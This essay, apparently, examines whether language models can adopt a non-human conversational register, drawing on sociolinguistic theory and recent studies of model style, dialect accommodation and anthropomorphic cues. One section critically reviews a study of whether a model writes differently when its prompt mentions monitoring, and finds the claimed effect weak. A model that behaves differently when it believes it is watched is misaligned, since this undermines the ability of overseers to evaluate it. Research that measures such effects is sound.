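# Whether a language model can adopt a non-human conversational register

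## What would count as a non-human register

Most people encounter large language models as chat assistants that reply in fluent, usually friendly prose. Users and developers can ask for another manner, and some ask for a machine-like one, with no "I", no apology and no greeting. People also change their language from one situation to another, and linguists call these varieties registers. Whether a language model can go further than people do, and converse in a way that is not human at all, depends partly on its training and partly on what "non-human" means.

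OpenAI publishes sample replies for the "personalities" that ChatGPT users can select. One sample prompt is "They read my message an hour ago. Am I overthinking this?" The Friendly reply begins with "Probably", adds that overthinking is no moral failing, attributes the silence to a busy life, and advises the user to set the worry aside because the mind will otherwise keep poking it "like a loose tooth". The Efficient reply states in three short sentences that the user is "assuming intent from silence", that an hour is not unusual, and that nothing follows without more data. The Efficient setting was originally called Robot, according to *GPT‑5.1* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of a new model.

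The Efficient reply drops the warmth, the loose tooth and the contractions. It does not drop the pronoun "I", which the Friendly reply never used. The content changes too, since the Friendly reply reassures and suggests what to do, while the Efficient one only corrects an inference. OpenAI describes a personality as style and tone, with no effect on what ChatGPT can do, and for other sample prompts that seems about right. When asked whether ants farm fungi, both settings give much the same biology, and Friendly adds a joke about a "forever marriage". Tone and substance are harder to separate in the replies about the unanswered message. Still, a person could have written either of those replies, and plenty of engineers would have written the Efficient one.

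### Register, dialect, style and persona

Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, define a register as a variety of language that goes with a particular situation of use. "Ok, see ya later" is an ordinary way to end a conversation but an almost inconceivable way to end a textbook. To describe a register, a linguist sets out the situation (who addresses whom, through what channel, for what purpose), the features that are common in it, and the function that links the two. Friends who talk face to face often use "I", "you" and questions because they are exchanging thoughts as they speak. A news reporter rarely needs these features because the report isn't addressed to anyone in particular.

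Very few registers have a word or construction that no other register uses. Conversation and news both contain nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions. So a text does not leave its register just by dropping "I"; its whole profile of frequencies has to change. Biber and Conrad also insist that the situation comes before the features. People use pronouns and questions because they are talking to someone. Giving a model a list of forbidden words roughly reverses this order, because it starts with the features.

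A dialect, such as Australian English or the speech of a region or social class, belongs to a group of speakers rather than to a situation. Linguists use "style" in different senses. Biber and Conrad keep it for the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period, whereas Wolfram and Schilling (2015), in *Dialects and Style*, use it for variation within one person's speech, as in "style-shifting". Their example is a parent who is on the telephone to a colleague, says "tummy" and "boo-boo" to a small child, and then returns to the call. "There are no single-style speakers," they write. A shift of style can draw on a register, a dialect or both, and they concede that there is no sharp line between the two. Someone who grew up speaking African American English, for example, may feel that both change at once when the tone becomes formal. Speakers shift for many reasons but, according to Allan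 Bell's theory of audience design, mainly for their listeners.

A persona is a type of person, not a variety of language. D'Onofrio (2020), in *Personae in sociolinguistic variation*, describes personae as social types with recognisable ways of being and speaking; the drill sergeant would be one. In work on language models, the word means a character, with traits and a manner of speaking, that someone tells or trains a model to present. One persona can use different registers for different tasks. In an example from OpenAI's help page, a user who has selected the Friendly persona and asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs gets plain working code, without the usual chat.

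### How a chat model comes by its manner

The friendly manner of a chat assistant comes from a particular stage of its training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describe the stages in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). A model first learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and forum arguments continue. A model with only this training is called a base model. Prediction requires considerable skill. To continue the worked solution of 347 × 28, a model needs some method of multiplication. To continue a forum argument, it needs some grasp of the people in it, including what they want and how they write.

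A base model can produce many registers and characters, and nothing in particular steers it toward the helpful ones. Developers can get a rough assistant from it by supplying a transcript of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and having the model write the Assistant's next turn. They then train the model itself, using worked examples, human preferences or rewards for correct answers, until it writes those turns the way they want. This later training is called post-training, and the Assistant is the default persona it produces. Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant from the model, as one would distinguish a character from the author of a story. They hold a version of the simulator view, in which a model produces text by simulating characters it learned from its training data.

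A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. It changes the model's input but not its parameters. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (Miller, 2026) gives one for programming work. The prompt opens by describing the system as a "stateless text-processing function", then forbids the first person, apologies and greetings, among other things. It supplies both a situation and a list of features, which most requests to "sound like a machine" do not.

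### Three senses of "non-human"

A text is non-human in cues when it lacks anthropomorphic cues, the features that invite a reader to see a human speaker behind it. One way to test for this is to count the cues. Miller listed 82 patterns, such as "I", "unfortunately" and "happy to help", and found 1,233 matches in one Claude model's ordinary replies to programming tasks, compared with 33 under the system prompt. Another way is to score the whole text. *HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) compares how probable a text is after "he said" or "she said" with how probable it is after "it said". "Hello!" scores as human and a string of computer code as non-human. The score measures how strongly a text gives the impression of an individual speaker. It doesn't show whether a person wrote the text, since people also write code.

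Compiler errors are another example. A compiler translates a programmer's code into a form that a machine can run, and when it can't, it prints a message such as "missing bracket, line 12". That message has no human cues, but a person chose the wording. In *Compiler Errors for Humans* (2015), Czaplicki, the designer of the programming language Elm, describes spending a couple of weeks improving its messages, on the grounds that a lot of compiler errors are awful. A later version of Elm had messages in the first person, such as "I got stuck here" (quoted in Changelog's *Teaching syntax with Elm 0.19.1*). The "I" did not make the compiler a speaker, and a person writes the wording whether or not it includes "I". A terse error message can therefore lack human cues and still belong to a register that programmers read every day.

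Being non-human in distribution is a matter of range: the text falls outside the registers that people use. Here the evidence has to be statistical. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, take 67 grammatical and lexical features from Biber's earlier work and turn each text into a list of 67 frequencies. They then measure how far a collection of model texts lies from a collection of human texts in the same register, using a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In words, its square is:

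MMD² = average similarity among the human texts + average similarity among the model texts − 2 × average similarity between human and model texts

The similarity of two texts is close to 1 when their frequencies nearly agree and falls towards 0 as they diverge. If the human and model texts follow the same distribution, the similarity terms in the distance between them cancel, leaving only sampling error. To estimate that error, Nieth and colleagues repeatedly draw two separate samples from the human texts and measure the distance between them. A model stands out only if its texts lie further from the human sample than human samples usually lie from one another.

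In one study, seven open models generated spoken conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, short stories and news reports from prompts that described the situation. Every model deviated from the human baseline in every register. The model closest to the baseline varied by register, and the larger models had no general advantage.

This is good evidence that models miss their target register, but it doesn't show that they land outside all human registers. A model that fails to match spoken conversation may have produced something closer to a magazine interview, which is also a human register. To rule that out, a researcher would need samples of every register people use, and of their mixtures. The method also compares collections rather than single texts. If a model wrote the same ordinary conversation a thousand times, each copy would pass as human, but the collection clearly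 would not. "Outside the human range" can therefore mean either a text that nobody would write or a set of texts that no population of writers would produce.

An invented code would be a clearer case. Suppose two programs negotiating a price settle on strings of symbols for "too high", "split the difference" and "done". No human register has a similar distribution of linguistic features, and counting pronouns would be irrelevant. But the programs would still be using the code to bargain as people do, and any market trader would recognise the moves in translation.

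The remaining sense concerns what the parties do. A speaker is non-human in disposition when its conversational choices, and not only its wording, differ from any person's. These choices include what it answers, when it asks, and whether it insists, apologises or lets a matter drop. Evidence for this has to come from behaviour across many situations. Marks and colleagues propose a similar test for their own theory, in which an assistant behaving in ways extremely different from real humans, fictional characters and other personas would count against the idea that the model is presenting a persona. This standard is stricter than being unlike any person, because a model that behaved like a fictional computer such as HAL 9000 would still be following a character that people wrote.

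Marks and colleagues also report an awkward example in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It worked out in its preliminary reasoning that the sum was right, then answered that it was incorrect, then that it was correct, and apologised for the confusion. The sentences are normal English and the apology is a clear anthropomorphic cue, but people do not spontaneously change their answer to a sum like this. Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the model had learned two incompatible things about the Assistant character, that it answers "No" to simple yes-or-no questions in arithmetic and that it is knowledgeable, and failed to combine them. They similarly treat a model's claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 as a limit of the model and not a trait of the character.

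That seems plausible for these cases, but the same explanation could be stretched to cover almost any odd behaviour. A fair test of disposition should look for choices that recur across subjects and persist in models that are plainly able to make the human choice. More promising candidates come from differences between an assistant's circumstances and a person's. Marks and colleagues mention ease with having no lasting memory and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself as traits that fiction seldom supplies. For instance, an assistant might abandon a conversation halfway without concern because another copy could pick it up, and might do so in very warm English. So far, the more familiar surprise is that an assistant talks as if it were human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies".

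### Whether human origins settle the matter

One could object that a language model learned its language from text that people wrote, so whatever it produces is human language. A non-human register would then be impossible, and this sorting would be unnecessary. Cheng and colleagues met the same difficulty in measuring human-like tone. They observe that humans produce all language, yet "I love you!" feels more human-like to many people than "2 + 2 = 4".

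On Biber and Conrad's definition, a non-human register would have to fall outside the human range and still serve a communicative function. Random characters fall outside every human register, but they are not a register of any kind because they have no function in any situation. Classifying registers by origin would be consistent, but the answer would always be "human", and no experiment could change it. Compiler errors would count as human, and so would the haggling programs' code, provided the programs had started from English. This classification would ignore differences that people evidently care about when they ask a model to stop sounding like a person.

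"Derived from human language" is best read as a description of a text's history, which leaves open how closely the text resembles human language and how its speaker behaves. That history does affect the burden of proof. A base model's training data contain code, technical manuals and many fictional robots, and Marks and colleagues cite evidence that internal features connected with chatbots such as Alexa are often active while a model writes as the Assistant. A model asked to write like a machine therefore has many human precedents to draw on. Imitation is the simpler explanation of a machine-like reply, and anyone who claims more has to show something in the reply that these precedents do not explain.

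## How people and models shift style for an audience

A machine-like reply may be just a shift in style like those people make every day, so it helps to know why people shift and how far. Sociolinguists have disagreed about the cause since the 1960s. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether language models do something similar.

### Attention, audience and identity

William Labov, whose 1966 study of New York City started much of this work, proposed that people speak more formally the more attention they pay to their own speech. He drew several styles from one person in a single interview by having them talk, read aloud and then read lists of words. Bell, in *Language style as audience design*, argued in 1984 that there was little evidence that attention was the cause. Much of the evidence came from an experiment by the psychologist George Mahl, who played noise through headphones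 so that people could not hear themselves, and sometimes turned them away from the interviewer. For one of Mahl's speakers, Labov found that noise lowered the share of standard "th", rather than "d", in words like "them" by 13 percentage points. Bell added the "th" in words like "thing", where noise lowered the share of standard forms by 10 points in one condition and raised it by 5 in the other, while turning the speaker away from the interviewer lowered it by 24 points in one condition and 9 in the other. For this sound, at least, seeing the listener mattered more than hearing oneself, though data from one speaker can't settle much.

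Bell had better evidence from New Zealand radio. Two Auckland stations shared their studios and some of their newsreaders, so the same person might read the news on both in one day. Bell counted how often a "t" between vowels sounded like a "d", which makes "writer" sound like "rider" and strikes New Zealanders as informal and American. All four shared newsreaders did this more on the local community station than on the national one, whose audience had higher status. The audience was the obvious difference, since the studio, the task and the kind of news were the same on both stations, and nobody has a good reason to think newsreaders concentrate harder on one of them.

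Nikolas Coupland measured the same sound in a recording of a Cardiff travel agency assistant and her clients. Unskilled workers used the informal form 80 per cent of the time and professionals never did. The assistant used it 67 per cent of the time with unskilled workers and 26 per cent with professionals. Bell took her speech to clients of her own class as a baseline and calculated that, across four such features, she moved on average about 55 per cent of the way towards the speech of lower-status clients. Her shifts with higher-status clients were slight and inconsistent.

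Bell's theory of audience design generalises from cases like these. It holds that speakers adjust their style most for the addressee, the person they are talking to. They adjust less for an auditor, who is in the group but not being addressed, and less again for an overhearer, who is within earshot but not part of the conversation. An eavesdropper has no effect, because the speaker doesn't know they are there. In one study that Bell reanalysed, a speaker of Hawaiian Creole moved 62 points towards standard English when he talked to a researcher instead of a friend, and 29 points when the researcher joined his group of friends. Bell had no comparable figures for overhearers, and called the idea that the effect halves at each step "pure supposition".

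Speakers also shift their style towards people who are not there. Bell calls these people referees and the shift referee design. Referees may belong to the speaker's own group. A boy in the English town of Reading, who had just returned to school after months of truancy, used far more nonstandard grammar with his teacher than he otherwise did, as if his friends were listening. Referees may also be outsiders whom the speaker admires, such as the Americans whose accent British pop singers put on.

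Audience design is better at describing whom speakers adjust to than at explaining why they adjust. In Howard Giles's accommodation theory, which Bell drew on, people converge on a listener's way of speaking to win approval, and keep their own or diverge to mark a distance. Listeners may find speakers who converge too much patronising or ingratiating. Speakers can also converge on the speech they expect rather than the speech they hear. In an experiment by Leslie Beebe, Thai speakers used more Chinese-sounding vowels with an ethnically Chinese listener who spoke standard Thai.

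Later work gives the speaker a more active role. Coupland, Penelope Eckert and Natalie Schilling-Estes all describe people who use style to present themselves as a certain kind of person, whoever is listening. Schilling-Estes analysed a conversation between an African American and a Lumbee Indian whose speech grew more alike at some points and less alike at others as they took up different stances and personas. Coupland objected that audience design gives too much weight to the listener and too little to the speaker. In *The Guidebook to Sociolinguistics*, Bell accepts some of these criticisms and now treats referee design as present in all speech rather than as an occasional exception. But Bell still holds that a borrowed style works only because listeners already associate it with somebody, which seems right and matters for robot voices.

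### Whether a model has a usual style, or a reason to leave it

All of these accounts require a speaker to have a habitual style to shift from and a reason to shift, whether for approval, distance or self-presentation. That style can be hard to identify even in a person. The travel assistant adapted so readily that Bell had difficulty identifying her natural style.

A base model continues whatever document it gets, so it has no usual style in this sense. Bell observed that one person's range of styles is nearly always narrower than the range between speakers in the community, because people imitate the differences they hear around them, but less strongly. A base model learned from many writers, and given a suitable opening it can write like people at either end of the community's range. Each text may be ordinary, but together they can cover a wider range than any one person could write.

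Post-training gives the Assistant something closer to a habit. The best human parallel is probably what Bell calls a house style. Labov compared sales staff in three New York department stores and found that their pronunciation of "r" differed twice as much by store as by the speaker's age or race. The encounters were too short for the staff to adapt to each customer, so they spoke to the customer they expected. An Assistant starts a conversation in much the same position, with little or no information about the user.

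It is less clear that a model has a reason to converge on its user's style. A base model doesn't need one, because any convergence could follow from predicting what comes next. Preference training makes some replies more probable because people or other models judged them better, which loosely resembles seeking approval. But that approval came from the raters, and the present user may want something else. One could call the raters the Assistant's referees, absent people whose tastes shape how it addresses someone else. New Zealand's newsreaders also had referees. In *Leaving Home*, Bell describes the Auckland stations as a gradient of styles with the BBC at the prestigious end. Their listeners mostly agreed that British pronunciation suited the news, but users may not agree in the same way about the Assistant's English.

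### Experiments on models

*Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2026) tests whether models converge on the other party's style in a conversation. The study used existing dialogues from three collections: everyday dialogues written by learners of English, film scripts, and interviews from the American broadcaster NPR. A model received at least the first five turns of a dialogue and then wrote one party's remaining turns. The sixteen models tested were the base and post-trained versions of eight models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The study could then compare each turn a model wrote with the original human turn and with a random turn from the same collection.

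For length, Blevins and colleagues used this score:

similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here a and b are the lengths of the reply and the turn before it, so a 15-word reply to a 10-word turn scores 0.8. They applied the same formula to the frequency of pronouns, articles and other function words. They also counted how many names a reply repeated and how many of its words were new.

In 39 of the 48 combinations of sixteen models and three collections, the models' replies were closer in length to the preceding turn than random turns were. In all 48, they repeated more of its names than random turns did. The models matched the length of the preceding turn more closely than the human replies did in 30 combinations, and reused more of its words in 38. Post-trained models generally adapted less to the preceding turn than base models did, though they repeated names more often than people do.

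The human baseline is rather low here. None of the dialogues is spontaneous, film characters converge less than people do in real conversations, and interviewers and guests have different roles. Reply length may also distort the count of new words, since a wordier model has more room for them and would look less convergent even if its style were otherwise unchanged. Still, the overshoot is hard to attribute to social skill, because a perfect predictor of these dialogues would, on average, converge exactly as much as the people in them did. A base model that converges more is probably copying too much from the preceding text, and Blevins and colleagues also suspect that the mechanism is very different from the human one.

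Matching someone's dialect is a harder test than matching the length of their sentences. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, prepared 287 requests in Standard American English and in other varieties, including British English, African American English and Singlish (colloquial Singapore English), with the content unchanged. They put these to ten series of open models at every stage of training that the developers had released. They ignored phrases that a reply had copied from the request and then calculated a ratio:

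convergence ratio = (dialect in replies to dialect requests − dialect in replies to standard requests) ÷ (dialect in dialect requests − dialect in standard requests)

"Dialect" here means how often a dialect feature occurs, as a share of the places where it could. A ratio of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means the user's dialect made no difference to the replies.

For British spelling, the base version of OLMo-2-7B had a ratio of 0.17, which fell to 0.06 after preference training. For African American English, the ratio was 0.02 in the base model and about zero once post-training had begun. The travel assistant's 55 per cent is a similar kind of fraction and far higher, though sounds and spellings are not directly comparable. When Kou and colleagues asked the trained model to reply in the user's variety, it produced African American features at 57 per cent of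 their rate in authentic text, against about 1 per cent by default. So post-training had changed the model's usual style far more than the styles it could produce.

Blevins and colleagues found strong convergence, but they measured different features. People also adapt some features and not others. When the linguist Peter Trudgill checked recordings of his own interviews in Norwich, he found that he had followed his informants closely in one sound and hardly at all in another. A model can therefore pick up a user's vocabulary and sentence length while keeping to standard grammar.

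In five deployed chatbots, the ratio was at most 0.009 for African American English but ranged from 0.12 to 0.50 for Nigerian Pidgin. Bell found a similar pattern in bilingual communities, where people accommodate more completely when the two ways of speaking differ more sharply. In one Scottish village area, any number of Gaelic speakers would switch to English for a single person who spoke no Gaelic. The chatbots may be treating Pidgin more as a language to answer in, and African American English more as a set of departures from the standard.

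Kou and colleagues also measured which of two otherwise identical answers each training step made more probable. After they adjusted for how probable the answers already were, preference training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten series. Their preregistered analysis, however, found a clear effect in only two of the ten. If the pattern holds, it resembles a human one, since people tend to converge towards more prestigious varieties.

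Training can restore some accommodation, but it can also make a model overshoot. When Kou and colleagues rewarded a small model for answering in dialect, it began to match users only after they had added 60,000 such examples, a third of the preference data. Its replies to Singlish speakers then contained up to nine times as many of the trained features as the users' own messages, an excess similar to that of Giles's patronising speaker. The model also began to use dialect with users of Standard English. Penalising overshooting and unrequested dialect as well kept dialect out of replies to Standard English users, as far as they could detect, and still increased matching on features outside the training data.

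*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) tested whether a model writes differently when its prompt mentions an observer, such as an auditor or overhearer. Four copies of GPT-5.2 debated whether AI has consciousness, in twenty ten-round debates under each of five prompts. Two prompts said that someone was monitoring and evaluating the debate, and one of these named university researchers. A third gave this task to an automated AI auditor, although elsewhere the paper describes this prompt as a rewording of the unmonitored one. A fourth ruled out any monitoring, and the fifth named researchers as an audience that was not evaluating anything. The main measure was how much the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) rose between the first round and the last.

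The ratio rose by 24.9 per cent under monitoring by university researchers, by 20.6 per cent without monitoring and by 17.7 per cent with the passive audience. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between researcher monitoring and the passive audience was statistically significant. The paper's title depends on the difference between watched and unwatched debates, which was not significant.

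The measure also depends on length. Words recur as a text goes on, so a longer text has a lower ratio even when the writer's habits are the same. If the number of different words grows as the two-thirds power of length, which is a rough approximation for prose, halving the length would raise the ratio by 26 per cent, slightly more than the rise in any of the five conditions. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo did not correct for this. The average length of messages differed by only about 3 per cent between conditions, which on the same assumption would change the ratio by about 1 per cent. But they give no lengths by round, so readers can't check whether messages became shorter during the debates. If messages shrank by about a sixth more in the monitored debates than in those with a passive audience, this alone would produce the gap.

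The effect on length was more reliable. Copies with an academic audience wrote messages averaging 1,239 characters, compared with about 1,200 in the other conditions. The researchers were auditors at most, because the copies were addressing one another, so Bell's theory would predict a small effect. However, the mention of academic readers may have affected length only by indicating what kind of document to write.

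In the remaining study, style depends on a label and hardly at all on the audience. Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, gave four models the first 25 words of Reddit posts and YouTube captions and had them write the rest. They inferred the writers' socioeconomic status from the topic, such as living on little money or going sailing. They compared the continuations with the originals on 94 measures, including the 67 from Biber that Nieth and colleagues used. On Reddit, 31 of the measures differed between lower- and higher-status writers. The models reproduced some of these differences, such as lower-status writers using more pronouns and adverbs, but missed or reversed others.

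These results are weak evidence about accommodation, since the models were continuing a person's text, not answering it. The human differences were also slight (about a seventh of a school grade on one readability scale) and would be hard to detect in 25 words. When the prompt didn't name the writer's status, the models used words of similar length for both groups. When it did, all four used shorter words than the lower-status writers had and longer words than the higher-status writers had. The status label seems to have led the models to imitate a stereotype of each group, which the writers' own text had not done.

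### The robot voice

"Talk like a robot" is a label of the same sort. A model that follows this instruction shifts its style towards an absent third party, the robot, rather than towards the human user it is addressing, so referee design is the natural description.

Trudgill found that British pop singers imitating American accents took up a few conspicuous features, such as sounding the "r" after a vowel, and made many mistakes. Bell points out that the mistakes need not matter, because the imitation only has to bring Americans to mind, and the audience at home may know the accent no better than the singer does. There is even less to get wrong when imitating a robot, because no community of native speakers could object, so the quality of the imitation depends on what listeners already recognise as a robot voice.

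The linguistic anthropologist Asif Agha calls the process behind such recognition "enregisterment". Through novels, jokes, films, lessons and comments on how others talk, people come to hear a set of forms as the speech of a particular kind of person. Agha's best-known example is Received Pronunciation, the prestigious British accent that the New Zealand newsreaders leaned towards. Nearly everyone in Britain can identify it and many can mock it, though few speak it. The robot voice is an extreme case of this gap between recognition and use, since a whole culture recognises it although nobody grew up speaking it.

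The stereotypical robot voice has some basis in real machines. Early speech synthesisers had flat intonation, and many programs print short messages without pronouns. The rest came from writers and performers. The robot in the 1960s American comedy *My Living Doll* made a catchphrase of "does not compute", the Daleks of *Doctor Who* shout in a monotone, and the android Data in *Star Trek* is supposed to be unable to use contractions. Someone imitating a robot will probably combine two or three of these features and say "affirmative" for "yes".

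Not all fictional machines talk like this, however. HAL 9000 refuses an order by saying, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." The reply uses contractions, an apology, a stated feeling and the first person, so it would break Miller's rules against such cues. A prompt that only says "sound like a computer" doesn't specify which computer. Most people who ask for it presumably want Data, not HAL, but they also learned that preference from fiction and comedy, or from using terse software.

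The way people address machines is another possible source. People type keywords into search engines without articles or greetings, and they give voice assistants short commands. Like Beebe's Thai speakers, they may be adjusting to what they expect of the listener rather than to anything it has said. Training data contain a good deal of this writing, so a model that replies in clipped fragments could be drawing on it as much as on machine output.

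Bell also cites Robert Le Page's conditions for successful imitation. The speaker must be able to identify the group, have access to its speech, have a motive, and still be able to change their own speech. Access, usually the obstacle for people, is no obstacle for a language model, which may well imitate a robot more consistently than a human comedian. That would make the model a better mimic, but the register would be no less human.

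If the robot voice is referee design, it should exaggerate a few well-known features and leave much of the Assistant's usual manner in place. Bassignana and colleagues' result suggests a similar pattern for social classes. Kou and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that models stereotype more when asked to imitate a dialect. For robots, one could check whether a model's replies more closely resemble the lines of fictional robots or the real output of programs.

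Real program output would be a poor guide for much of a conversation. Programs report errors, times and file sizes, but very rarely answer questions such as whether a friend's silence means something. A model answering that question in a machine's voice has few examples to follow outside fiction and comedy, where people wrote the machine's lines.

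## Removing human cues by instruction

A developer who wants a machine-like assistant can list the features that make text sound human and forbid them, rather than name a robot for it to imitate. Several groups of researchers have drawn up such lists but disagree about how long they should be.

### What counts as a cue

DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) sorted anthropomorphic cues into 19 types in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*. They collected 395 exchanges from 50 sources, mostly recent news articles and social media posts, in which someone had described a chatbot's output as human-like or harmful. At least two researchers read each reply and marked every expression that a reader might take as human.

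Some of the 19 types concern wording, such as politeness, hedging and slang, but most are claims about the speaker. These include claims to have emotions, intentions, a friendship with the user, memories of earlier conversations or a right to privacy. They also include claims to have a body, as in this reply from Google's Gemini, "Yes, I absolutely experience qualia when I eat pizza!"

Even a denial can be a human cue. "I'm just a language model!" partly distinguishes the speaker from people, but DeVrio and colleagues point out that it also suggests the speaker can assess itself. Similarly, "I don't want to love-bomb you", from Microsoft's Bing Chat, implies that the speaker could want to.

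This method is good for finding kinds of cue, but it can't show how common each kind is or how strongly it affects readers, because the researchers looked for striking cases and interpreted them generously. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) did a similar exercise with ChatGPT's replies and identified 17 behaviours. These again include apologies, empathy and self-reference, but also reasoning, with the example "The best language to learn for your career depends", and references to having a body, with the example "I see". If the list is this broad, almost any useful answer contains a human cue, and a model could avoid them all only by not replying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks and remedies, makes the more moderate claim that people may read human qualities into a recognisably non-human system simply because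 it converses with them.

### What people remove by hand

In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) let 350 American crowdworkers decide which cues were human-like. Each worker read four chatbot replies, highlighted whatever seemed human-like and rewrote each reply to make it less so. Two workers read each of the 700 replies, and at least one of them found something human-like in about 80 per cent of the replies.

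The researchers sorted the edits into 28 types, 13 of which they had not found in earlier literature. Workers almost always removed "I". They also cut apologies, thanks, opinions, advice and questions about the user's views. Some deleted details the user hadn't asked for, because they felt that over-explaining suggests a thought process. Others corrected grammar and arithmetic, because they saw mistakes as human.

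Some of these edits made opposite changes. Workers took "maybe" out of an answer about dog breeds, but added "may" to an opinion about migration. They removed customer-service politeness from some replies and made rude ones more polite. In a reply that claimed to have been a teenager from 2008 to 2012, one worker changed "teenager" to "AI", so the reply still described a personal past. *Dehumanizing Machines* did not test whether new readers found the edited replies less human, and it seems doubtful that they would for an edit like this last one.

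When people replaced text rather than just deleting it, much of the new text was formal English. Some was closer to science fiction: "I'm ready!" became "Prepared for input.", and a friendly remark to a gardener became "Your efficiency means that you may have a surplus of cuttings." Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues connect such edits with the robots of popular culture. People trying to write less like a human seem to use either a formal register or the voice of a fictional robot.

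### Seven rules for a programming assistant

Miller's system prompt is a more systematic attempt and rules out the robot voice of fiction. It is meant for programming tools, where, Miller argues, a chatty manner draws programmers' attention to tone when they should be checking the work. "I've fixed the bug" implies that someone has verified the fix, whereas a programmer who reads "Applied patch to line 42" has a specific change to check.

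The prompt has seven rules. Miller wrote the example sentences below, so they are not model output. The last column gives the number of matches for each rule in the experiment, first without the prompt and then with it.

| Rule | Before | After | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No first person | "Let me read the file." | "Reading the file." | 735 → 1 |
| No feelings | "Unfortunately, the test fails." | "The test fails." | 119 → 0 |
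| No hedging | "It seems like … might be a race condition." | "Race condition in the connection pool. Unverified." | 116 → 23 |
| No preferences | "It would be better to use a hash map." | "Hash map: O(1) lookup. Array: O(n)." | 3 → 1 |
| No continuity | "As mentioned earlier, the config needs updating." | "The config requires tls_cert_path." | 4 → 6 |
| No conversational framing | "So the issue is that the parser can't handle nesting." | "Parser fails at depth > 3." | 178 → 2 |
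| No social performance | "Hi there! Happy to help with your code review!" | "Reading the diff." | 78 → 0 |

In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 worked on 30 programming tasks, such as diagnosing errors and reviewing code. Each conversation had two turns, the task and then a short follow-up such as "OK." or "Right. What about edge cases?" Miller ran every task 13 times with the prompt and 13 times with no system prompt, for a total of 780 conversations. The counts exclude code blocks, so they don't include greetings in a program's code.

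The rows add up to the 1,233 and 33 matches already mentioned. Under the prompt, 363 of the 390 conversations had no matches. Several of the remaining matches were false alarms. For example, "could be shorter" described how long a piece of data lasts in a program, not a speaker's doubt. The increase for continuity probably has a similar cause, since "earlier" can refer to the order of events in code.

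At least fifteen of the 82 patterns appear word for word in the prompt, including "I" and "unfortunately", so part of the drop only shows that the model can avoid words it has been told to avoid. But none of the patterns for social performance appear in the prompt, and phrases like "happy to help" and "hope this helps" also disappeared, so the model was following the general rule as well as the list.

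Conversations under the prompt were also shorter, with an average of 267 words instead of 528, and a shorter text has less room for cues. Dividing by length gives a fairer comparison:

without the prompt: 1,233 ÷ (390 × 528) ≈ 6.0 matches per 1,000 words

with the prompt: 33 ÷ (390 × 267) ≈ 0.3 matches per 1,000 words

After the correction, the cut is roughly 95 per cent instead of 97. This is approximate because Miller counted matches only in prose, while the word counts may include code. If code made up a third of the words without the prompt and two-thirds with it, the cut would still be about 89 per cent. So shorter replies explain little of the result. It is not known whether other models would comply as well, or whether this one would over a long working session.

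### A second measure, and its bias

A list of patterns misses any cue that isn't on it. Miller therefore added a measure based on AnthroScore, which Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, designed for texts about technology. Their method takes a sentence that mentions, say, a computer system, and hides the mention. "The system refused to answer" becomes "___ refused to answer". A language model called RoBERTa, which was built to fill in blanks, then estimates how likely each pronoun is in the gap:

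A = log(probability of human pronouns ÷ probability of non-human pronouns)

A score of 0 means that "he" or "she" is as likely as "it". Because the logarithm is natural, a score of 1 means that the human pronouns are about 2.7 times as likely. A text's score is the average of its sentences' scores. To check the measure, two of the researchers judged 400 sentences without seeing the scores. The sentences they considered anthropomorphic were more likely to score above average.

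Miller adapted a score to text written by a system, which seldom mentions the system by name. The adapted method replaces the first "I" or "my" in a sentence with a blank. If there is neither, it adds "The" and a blank at the start, so "The test fails" becomes the odd string "The ___ The test fails". The average score fell from −0.96 without the prompt to −1.94 with it, which means "it" went from about 2.6 times to about 7 times as likely as a human pronoun to fill the blank.

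Miller acknowledges that the added blank favours "it" whatever the sentence is about, because "it" has grammatical uses that "he" and "she" lack. Under the prompt, 99 per cent of sentences needed the added blank, compared with 77 per cent otherwise. This difference could account for the whole drop only if sentences with an added blank scored about 4.5 points lower than sentences with a hidden "I". That is a large gap, but a blank in place of "I" in "I checked the logs" does suggest a person, and Miller gives no separate scores for the two kinds of sentence. The measure therefore partly counts missing "I"s again, so it adds less to the pattern counts than it seems to. HumT, the score from *HUMT DUMT* that compares "he said" with "it said", would avoid this problem because it treats every text the same way.

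### A terse register that people already use

The prompt clearly reduced the human cues in the replies. It is much less clear that the replies fell outside the registers people use, because people have often had reasons to write without "I", feelings or greetings.

Telegraph companies charged by the word, so customers wrote telegrams like "ARRIVING TUESDAY STOP MEET TRAIN". Programmers describe each change to a shared codebase in a short commit message, which by convention they phrase as a command, such as "Fix crash on empty input". They also write the log lines a program prints while it runs, such as "Connection refused" or "Retrying in 5 seconds". "Reading the file." would pass unnoticed in a log, and "Parser fails at depth > 3." would make a good title for a bug report. "Race condition in the connection pool. Unverified." sounds like a note one engineer leaves for another at the end of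 a shift.

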